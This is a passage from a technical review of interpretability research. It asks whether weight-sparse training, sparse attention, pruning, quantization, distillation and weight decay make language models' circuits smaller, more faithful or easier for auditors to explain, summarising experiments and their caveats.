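Deleting nodes changes a model's behavior, so a search over thousands of nodes can find a subset that gives the right answers in a way the complete model never did. For example, the complete model might contain many nodes that push toward a wrong answer and many that cancel them. Deleting more of one group than the other could create a preference that the complete model did not have.

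In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such errors in two-layer models trained on short stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, even though Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

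Drori then searched for a circuit that followed a nonsensical rule, which the model had no reason to learn. The circuit had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words with a male name. The search found about 30 nodes that followed the rule with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical rule needed a larger circuit, but a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to prove that the model uses it.

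Circuits for the real tasks could also misrepresent how the complete model works. One attention head attended mainly to the person's name in the complete model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned head still worked because the search had kept only values that responded to names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing. In another circuit, a node indicated whether the first person in a sentence was female, but it did not do so in the complete model.

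The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work when the names differ in gender, and Drori used only such sentences to search for circuits. The complete model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used only the second rule and was nearly always wrong on same-gender sentences.

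Layer normalization may cause part of the problem. Deleting most nodes leaves weaker signals in the residual stream, and normalization scales them up, which exaggerates the effect of the remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling improved results on the new sentences in one model but worsened them in a smaller one.

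Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that averages may have given more faithful ones, though these needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used the same search on dense and sparse models, but the errors still leave the 16-fold figure uncertain, because a stricter search could enlarge the two models' circuits by different amounts. The errors do not show that sparse training fails.

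A commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test. Once the search has found a circuit, an adversary deletes whichever combination of the other nodes raises the loss most. A circuit that passed could not depend on a lucky set of deletions. The explanation of bracket counting is already better supported than most, because Gao and colleagues confirmed its prediction in the complete model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

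Another way to avoid choosing a circuit is to explain individual weights on ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for weights in the MLP layers. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions as rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current token is `import` or `from`".

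To test a rule, they switched the weight off except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They called this fraction the recovery. They also did the reverse, leaving the weight on only where the rule did not apply, and called the repaired fraction the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, so the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excluded rules that were almost always true. The strictest version of the test required the rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text.

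| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. Even in the best model, most of the remaining weights had no reliable explanation. The pass rate also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

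The difference between sparse and dense models may come partly from how much each weight matters. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and the dense models had very few of them. Sparse models still help an auditor, since a few important weights are easier to study than many weak ones. But the test does not show how much of the difference comes from clearer meanings and how much from stronger effects.

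Explaining weights can reveal details that explanations of neurons miss. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others matter for numbers with two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, but others reduce its activation for verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

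The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They also use only nearby tokens, which can be too little context. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. A rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. A weight that depends on the meaning of a whole paragraph would fail the test even if a person could explain it.

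### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Weight-sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable models, so they would be more useful to auditors if they also helped explain dense ones. While training a sparse model, Gao and colleagues tried to connect it to a finished dense model with bridges, which are small networks that translate activations between the two. They placed a bridge before each attention module and each MLP.

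Training rewards accurate translation between the two models in both directions. It also runs the early layers in one model and the remaining layers in the other, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's. With four-layer models, for instance, the dense model might run the first two layers and the sparse model the last two. This encourages the sparse model to match the dense model's computation at each layer as well as its final output.

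In one test, Gao and colleagues found a dimension in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but less strongly. These are two hand-picked examples from small models. Gao and colleagues suggest that training a bridged model only on an important type of behavior, such as deception or refusal, could make the method practical for larger models.

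Without bridges, it is doubtful that a sparse model and a dense model do a task the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75 percent of its weights at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one list. If the lists share eight heads, for example, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

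The average overlap between the heads chosen in the two models was 0.028, or about half a head out of ten, when the program broke ties at random. It was 0.666 when the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, because many heads had equal scores and the program tended to choose the same ones in both models. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

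Extraction was also hard to judge within a single model. Groups of connections from repeated extractions overlapped by about 0.8, but chance alone gave 0.75 to 0.77 at 75 percent sparsity. The low overlap between the models therefore does not support the claim that they share a circuit, but it does not prove that they use different methods. The sparse model also had far more nonzero weights than the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues.

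Some of the extracted nodes had the expected role. Sheng and Fu removed nodes that the sparse model used for proofs combining two rules but not for proofs using either rule alone. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99 percent. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how much loss they allowed, how they broke ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

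### Removing attention connections after training

Making an existing model sparser takes much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, at least for attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained two finished models to use fewer attention edges. An attention edge is a path through which one head moves information from one token to another. Standard attention gives every available token at least a tiny weight, so almost all possible edges exist.

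Draye and colleagues added a gate to each edge. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the match between the query and the key, and a closed gate blocks the edge completely. Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

The limit τ is slightly above the original model's loss. Training minimizes the number of open gates plus λ × (prediction loss − τ). If the loss is above the limit, λ increases and training gives more weight to prediction. If the loss is below the limit, λ decreases and training closes more gates. Because λ adjusts this way, researchers don't have to choose in advance how many edges to keep.

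| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits, and OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. On average, each head in the sparse GPT-2 had far less than one open edge per token, so most heads moved no information at most positions.

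To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads and edges by their effect on one prediction, then kept the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Sparse training shrank GPT-2's circuit for copying a sequence of letters from 61 heads to 9. On other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives an object, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

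The reduction in edges is partly automatic. GPT-2 kept only about 1 in 451 possible edges and OLMo-7B about 1 in 227, so even a circuit that included every remaining edge would have had far fewer edges than before. The drop in attention heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler, but it is much smaller.

A small model trained to add two-digit numbers learned a simpler computation with sparse attention than with ordinary attention. The ordinary version spread information about each digit over many positions. With sparse attention, one layer read the two digits to be added, and the next read the carry only when there was one. This is recognizably the usual method of adding by hand.

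Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information came from, but doesn't make the neurons in the MLPs less mixed. To study features too, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce the outputs of MLPs from features in the same and earlier layers. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced the main connection from features for "large" to the prediction "small". This connection passed through five attention heads in the sparse GPT-2 and more than forty in the original. Computing a graph of such connections took minutes for the sparse model instead of hours.

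The transcoders may have distorted these graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. This problem does not affect the counts of heads and edges, which Draye and colleagues obtained without transcoders.

The extra training also changed how GPT-2 worked. Only about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same before and after. Draye and colleagues also compared individual edges within each head and found an overlap of 5 to 10 percent, against 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. An auditor therefore could not rely on the sparse version to explain the original. The developer would have to release the sparse version instead, which seems more realistic here than with weight-sparse models because the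 loss in performance is small.

### Sparse attention built for speed

Developers also make attention sparse to save computation, especially on long texts, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the text's length. Draye and colleagues' method does not save computation, because it still computes the match between every query and key to decide which gates to open. Their software ran slightly less efficiently than a standard fast version of attention.

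A model can save computation by letting each token read only from a fixed window of nearby tokens. This helps an auditor a little, because an attention head cannot read directly from anything outside the window. But information can still travel farther over several layers, and the window does not show which of the nearby tokens mattered. Draye and colleagues note that such patterns are chosen by hand and do not reflect the computation the model has learned.

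Top-k attention instead lets each token read from the k earlier tokens with the highest scores. This follows the model's attention scores more closely, but k has to be large enough for the tokens that need the most context. If each token read from 1,000 out of 100,000 tokens, 99 percent of the edges would be removed, but an auditor would still have 1,000 to consider for each token and head. Draye and colleagues' method can leave a head with no edges at one token and several at another, which no fixed k allows.

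These are reasons to expect a smaller benefit from attention designed for speed, but they are not measurements. Draye and colleagues did not extract circuits from models with top-k or windowed attention, so their 97-fold reduction is weak evidence about how readable those models are.

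## Does compressing a finished model make it easier to understand?

Developers rarely train models with sparse weights, but they often compress models after training. A compressed model needs less memory and can run faster or on cheaper hardware. For example, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. If compression also simplified how a model works, auditors would get more readable models without extra work.

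The main compression methods are pruning, quantization and distillation. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them to fewer possible values; 4-bit quantization, for example, allows 16 values. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher.

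Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A newer method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Wanda would remove a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 before a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 2. Developers usually finetune a pruned model, training it a little more to recover lost accuracy.

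### Single units in a pruned network

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning clears away clutter that hides a simpler computation, forces concepts into less readable forms, or makes no difference. They repeatedly removed 20 percent of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, reset the other weights to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped with regions labeled as one concept, such as a color or an object. The overlap only had to reach 5 percent of the two regions' combined area.

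The number of interpretable units never rose, and it hardly fell until more than 90 percent of the weights had been removed, when accuracy also began to fall. With 89 percent of the weights removed, nearly 80 percent of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those still responded to the same concept. The weights the network didn't need for accuracy therefore weren't making its units hard to interpret. But testing units one at a time cannot show whether the network had started to combine them in a simpler way.

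### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for simpler combinations in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the model's weights, then finetuned it either on labeled images or by distillation from the original. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original's at 70 percent sparsity but fell by about 20 points at 90 percent.

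Finetuning changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way. This control changed the interpretation of several results. One test measured how well a class's most important neurons distinguished it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the finetuned unpruned copy, and 0.791 in a finetuned model with 70 percent of its weights removed. Finetuning, rather than pruning, therefore caused the drop, and pruning may have reduced it.

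Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Zhang measured this with a modularity gap, the difference between how cleanly the real weights split and how cleanly randomly shuffled weights do. The gap doubled to 0.54 at 70 percent sparsity, but most of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place, the gap was 0.33.

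To see whether decisions became simpler too, Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to the class, including its mistakes. Zhang used mean ablation and a mask search like that of Gao and colleagues, but limited the amplification from layer normalization that may have distorted Drori's circuits.

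Normalization might divide activations by 10 in the complete model but by only 2 in the circuit, because ablation shrinks the total signal. A remaining activation of 1 would then become 0.5 instead of 0.1. Zhang's correction divides by the circuit's scale or the complete model's scale on the same image, whichever is larger. Without it, the original model's circuits lost much more fidelity than circuits from the models at 90 percent sparsity, which would have made the pruned models' circuits look smaller by comparison.

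Zhang then trimmed the circuits for each class to matched fidelity. The pruned models in this table used Wanda and finetuning on labels:

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of nodes | Weights in circuit, share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70 percent sparsity | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90 percent sparsity | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

In all four Wanda models, including the two that recovered through distillation, circuits grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes on top of about 11,000 in the original model's average circuit. Finetuning alone accounted for some of the growth. The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

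The evidence that pruning didn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them, because pruned models are more sensitive to ablation. After mean ablation of a random 10 percent of nodes, the original model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, while models at 70 percent sparsity kept about half and those at 90 percent kept almost none. Pruned circuits may therefore need extra nodes to withstand the ablation. When Zhang replaced the ablated activations with ones from other images instead of averages, the circuits at 90 percent sparsity were no longer clearly larger, though no version of the test made them clearly smaller.

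A circuit's size matters only if the circuit contains what the model relies on. To check this, Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without finetuning, then restored only weights between nodes in one class's original circuit. Pruning cut accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's circuit undid 93 percent of the damage from the pruning method Wanda, measured by the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring a similar number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. This is evidence that the original model's circuits contain what it relies on, but Zhang did not run the test on circuits from pruned models.

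### Why sparse training may work better than pruning

Zhang's result seems to conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, who found circuits with one-sixteenth as many edges in language models trained with sparse weights. The results differ partly because they counted different things, and Zhang's pruned circuits also look much smaller when measured by number of weights. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Drori counted nodes in sparsely trained language models and still mostly found smaller circuits.

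Zhang suggests that timing matters because a model that is sparse during training can organize its computation around its few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that has already formed. Wanda and magnitude pruning also don't account for which class a weight serves, so they do nothing to separate the classes.

Other results complicate this explanation. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in language models that were already trained, and the models' circuits still ended up with fewer heads. Their method gradually closed connections while the model kept learning, so what matters may be whether a model can reorganize as it becomes sparse. But Frankle and Bau retrained their network from near the start of training after each round of pruning, and it did not gain interpretable units. However, they used the finished network to choose which weights to keep,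 and they didn't measure circuits.

The two studies also differ in the degree of sparsity and the type of model. Gao and colleagues kept as few as 1 weight in 1,000, while Zhang kept at least 1 in 10. Predicting code may also be easier to break into small steps than recognizing an alligator. Training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start, as Zhang proposes, would test the effect of timing without changing the type of model.

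### How pruning can reverse a known circuit

Pruning can also make a circuit give the wrong answer while leaving all its attention heads in place. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied a GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something. If a text mentions Mary and John and then describes John handing a drink to someone, the circuit predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output.

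Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30, 50 or 70 percent of the attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen at random or by the size of their weights. Unpruned GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8 percent of the time. Removing the 50 percent of heads with the smallest weights eliminated the name movers, and accuracy fell to 45.7 percent, close to chance. Removing the 30 percent of neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7 percent. One name mover now put 65 percent of its attention on the wrong name and 5 percent on the right one.

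An auditor who checked only whether the known heads were still present would have missed this reversal. Perplexity was also misleading. A model with 30 percent of its heads removed at random had a worse perplexity than the model with the reversed circuit (140.1 versus 74.6) but chose the right name more often. Both models were visibly damaged, since unpruned GPT-2 had a perplexity of 11.5. Finetuning might have repaired the circuit, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not try it.

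The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, which supply information that the heads need, but they describe removing the neurons with the smallest input weights.

### Do old explanations still apply?

Auditors may study the original version of a model while its developer releases a compressed one. They then need to know whether explanations of the original also apply to the compressed model, which is a different question from whether the compressed model is easier to understand. Few studies have examined either question for quantized models.

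An SAE trained on a language model can remain accurate after the model is pruned. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied the original model's SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the weights with the pruning method Wanda. The share of variation in the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent. They conclude that SAEs remain usable up to this level of sparsity. But pruning also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the SAE was reconstructing the activations of a model that could barely predict text.

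Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for latents that matched those from the original. Rare latents were the most likely to have a match. In Gemma 3 with the smallest 30 percent of its weights removed, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 14.6 percent of the most common fifth. This may partly reflect how they trained the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4 percent of their latents, so a shared starting point could explain many of the matches. It would raise the match rate most for rare latents, because training changes them less often.

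Duan (2026) avoided this problem in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* by using the same SAE on both versions of each model. Duan rounded the weights to between 4 and 8 bits and counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Surviving latents, Pythia-70M | Surviving latents, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma-2-2B's perplexity |
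|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the latents fell below the cutoff. Most of the latents lost at 6 or 7 bits became less accurate but did not disappear. The counts depend on the cutoff, and with a cutoff of 0.8, about 80 percent of Pythia's latents would stay above it at 6 bits. Latents with strong peak activations were the most likely to remain above the cutoff, and common latents were again more likely to be lost than rare ones. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged mostly the same latents.

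These results suggest that auditors can reuse explanations at 8 bits but should recheck them at 4 bits. However, Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and many developers use methods that do less damage. Duan also did not test whether the changes affected steering or audits.

Coarser measures, which count neurons without checking whether each one kept its meaning, show less change. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used more refined 8-bit and 4-bit methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Quantization barely changed the number of neurons that stayed near zero on every input. In the three layers they examined, the number that contributed strongly to predictions rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B.

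### Distilled models

Distillation can produce smaller circuits, but most of the evidence comes from one pair of small models. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. From each model, they extracted a circuit that kept about 80 percent of that model's preference for the right number. The student's circuit was much smaller, and one of its MLPs performed the functions of two in the teacher.

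The student also relied more on each part. Ablating the head that helps find the next number reduced the student's preference for the right answer by 78 percent and the teacher's by 35 percent. This makes important parts easier to find, since fewer other parts compensate when a researcher removes one, but it also makes the student less robust. The smaller circuit may simply reflect the student's size and weaker performance. A six-layer model trained without a teacher would have been a useful control.

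An explanation of the teacher may still apply to the distilled model on one task but not on another. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that DistilGPT-2 chose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John only 35.2 percent of the time, and no head had taken over the name movers' role. On a task that requires a war's end date to be later than its start date, it scored 87.3 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for GPT-2. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 appeared to compare the years as a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 does, with nearly the same attention pattern.

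Distillation may not have moved the head. The developers initialized DistilGPT-2 with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so its layer 4 may have begun as GPT-2's layer 9. The head has the same number within both layers, and the three main heads that Haskins and Adams matched in the number task also have matching numbers. Students that start from random weights might resemble their teachers less closely.

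*Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training a student model to match the teacher model's circuits as well as its outputs. Students trained this way outperformed those trained on outputs alone and used mechanisms closer to the teacher's. This could make it easier to apply explanations of the teacher to the student, although it would not make the circuits simpler.

### Rewriting weights for auditors

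A compression technique can also help auditors when they use it to rewrite a model's weights in a more readable form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. They look for the matrices that minimize the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights in A and B. Here h is the matrix's input on sample text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if ten outputs all depend on the sum of the same ten inputs, W needs 100 weights to represent this, but a single unit needs only 20, ten to read the inputs and ten to write the sum.

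Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. At the same prediction loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from transcoders, which learn a separate sparse substitute for an MLP. Fitting the new matrices also took less than 1 percent as much data as fitting transcoders. Two exact factorizations with dense matrices needed more edges, so the advantage came from sparse connections, not just from factoring. As with weight-sparse training, though, counting edges favors a method designed to produce few edges.

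They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. Small errors added up across layers, so they finetuned the nonzero weights, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Circuits from the two models had similar numbers of edges on two tasks, and the rewritten model did better on two others. The comparison model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on activations, so it was much less sparse than the models Gao and colleagues trained.

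The rewritten GPT-2 only approximates the original, and finetuning could change how it works, so auditors would still need to check their explanations on the model people use. The units are not always easy to understand either. In a circuit for comparing years, four of the six units that Yan and colleagues inspected seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, while the other two responded to syntax or names. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit represents a single concept or works independently of the others.

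## Does weight decay favor algorithms that people can reverse-engineer?

Weight decay limits the size of a model's weights, not their number, and it is already a standard part of training language models. After the usual update at each training step, the optimizer also shrinks every weight slightly:

new weight = updated weight − γλ × old weight

Here γ is the learning rate, which scales every update, and λ is the strength of the decay. If γ is 0.001 and λ is 1, decay shrinks each weight by 0.1 percent per step, so a weight that no longer helps prediction falls to about 37 percent of its size after 1,000 steps. The effect is similar to adding a loss term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so weights stay large only if they improve predictions enough to offset this penalty. Unlike the training method of Gao and colleagues, weight decay does not make weights exactly zero.

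Developers use weight decay to improve performance on new data and keep training stable. It could also help auditors if it leads a model to replace memorized answers with a general rule, because they can look for a rule. The best evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic.

### A network that adds on a circle

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network gets all its training examples right early on but learns to handle new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained it on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but took around 10,000 epochs (passes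 through the training data) to get nearly all the other pairs right.

The algorithm they found works like a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock, the hour hand has moved from 300 degrees to 450, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity,

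cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a logit, a score that the model later converts into a probability. The logit is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

Each term is largest when c is the right answer. One value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, but with k = 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two terms rules it out. This network used five values of k, called frequencies.

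Tests by Nanda and colleagues supported the explanation. Formulas with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent.

They then used the explanation to study training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them.

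| Epochs | What changed inside the network | Performance on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorized the training pairs | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric algorithm formed, and total squared weight fell | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded, and total squared weight fell sharply | Rose suddenly |

An auditor who only tested the network's answers would have seen almost no change for 8,000 epochs while the new algorithm was forming.

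Networks trained without weight decay or a substitute never grokked in these experiments. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked as a substitute at two of the three strengths tested. But the trigonometric formula explained only 71 to 89 percent of the variation in those networks' logits, compared with 95 percent in the main network.

Nanda and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on the weights did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths they tried, though other settings might have worked. Ten weights of 0.1 have the same L1 penalty as a single weight of 1, but their squares add up to only a tenth as much. Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, therefore favors spreading a computation over many weights, while an L1 penalty does not. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the trigonometric algorithm needs this spreading. If so, the L1 penalty prevented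 the model from learning the algorithm that people were able to reverse-engineer, because it encourages sparse weights.

### Why a general rule can need less weight

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why weight decay favors the general algorithm. They use "circuit" loosely to mean any mechanism that turns inputs into logits. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logit it produces per unit of parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

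Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger logits and therefore larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights. If two circuits give the same answers, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the one that produces the same logits with smaller weights and weakening the other.

A memorizing circuit needs additional weight for each example it stores, while a general circuit can handle new examples without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both circuits must produce a logit of 10. The general circuit needs a squared weight norm of 400 regardless of the number of training examples, and the memorizing circuit needs 0.5 per training example.

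| Training examples | Norm, memorizing | Efficiency, memorizing | Norm, general | Efficiency, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 3,200 | 40 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.5 |

The critical dataset size in this example is 800. Weight decay favors the memorizing circuit below that size and the general circuit above it. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays the same.

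For the delay to occur, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, or the network would use it from the start. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues found no delay when both were learned at the same speed. When the general circuit was less efficient, the simulated network never generalized.

They tested the theory on networks that learned modular addition. To measure how large the weights must be for memorizing, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, while networks that used the general algorithm did not.

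The theory also predicted an effect called ungrokking. Researchers took a network that had learned to add every pair correctly and continued training it on only some of the pairs. If this subset was small enough, the network went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero. As predicted, the change was sharp and happened at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. If larger models behave similarly, finetuning on a small dataset could replace a mechanism that auditors have already explained.

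Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up using both. Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking, in which accuracy on new pairs improves late in training but stops well short of 100 percent. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly showed this, including one that reached 83 percent. This result is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

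One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the final outcome. When they used a modulus of 53 instead of 113, networks never generalized with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. Perhaps the networks with λ = 1 only needed more training, since stronger decay also speeds up grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

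### Is the efficient algorithm a readable one?

The definition of efficiency doesn't consider whether people can understand a circuit. Modular addition was a favorable case because it has a short exact solution that uses familiar mathematics. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". For a task like recognizing sarcasm, the most efficient general circuit might have no short description.

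Similar networks may also solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and varied how much their attention could depend on the input. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention mostly used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and that networks with fixed, equal attention used a different one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

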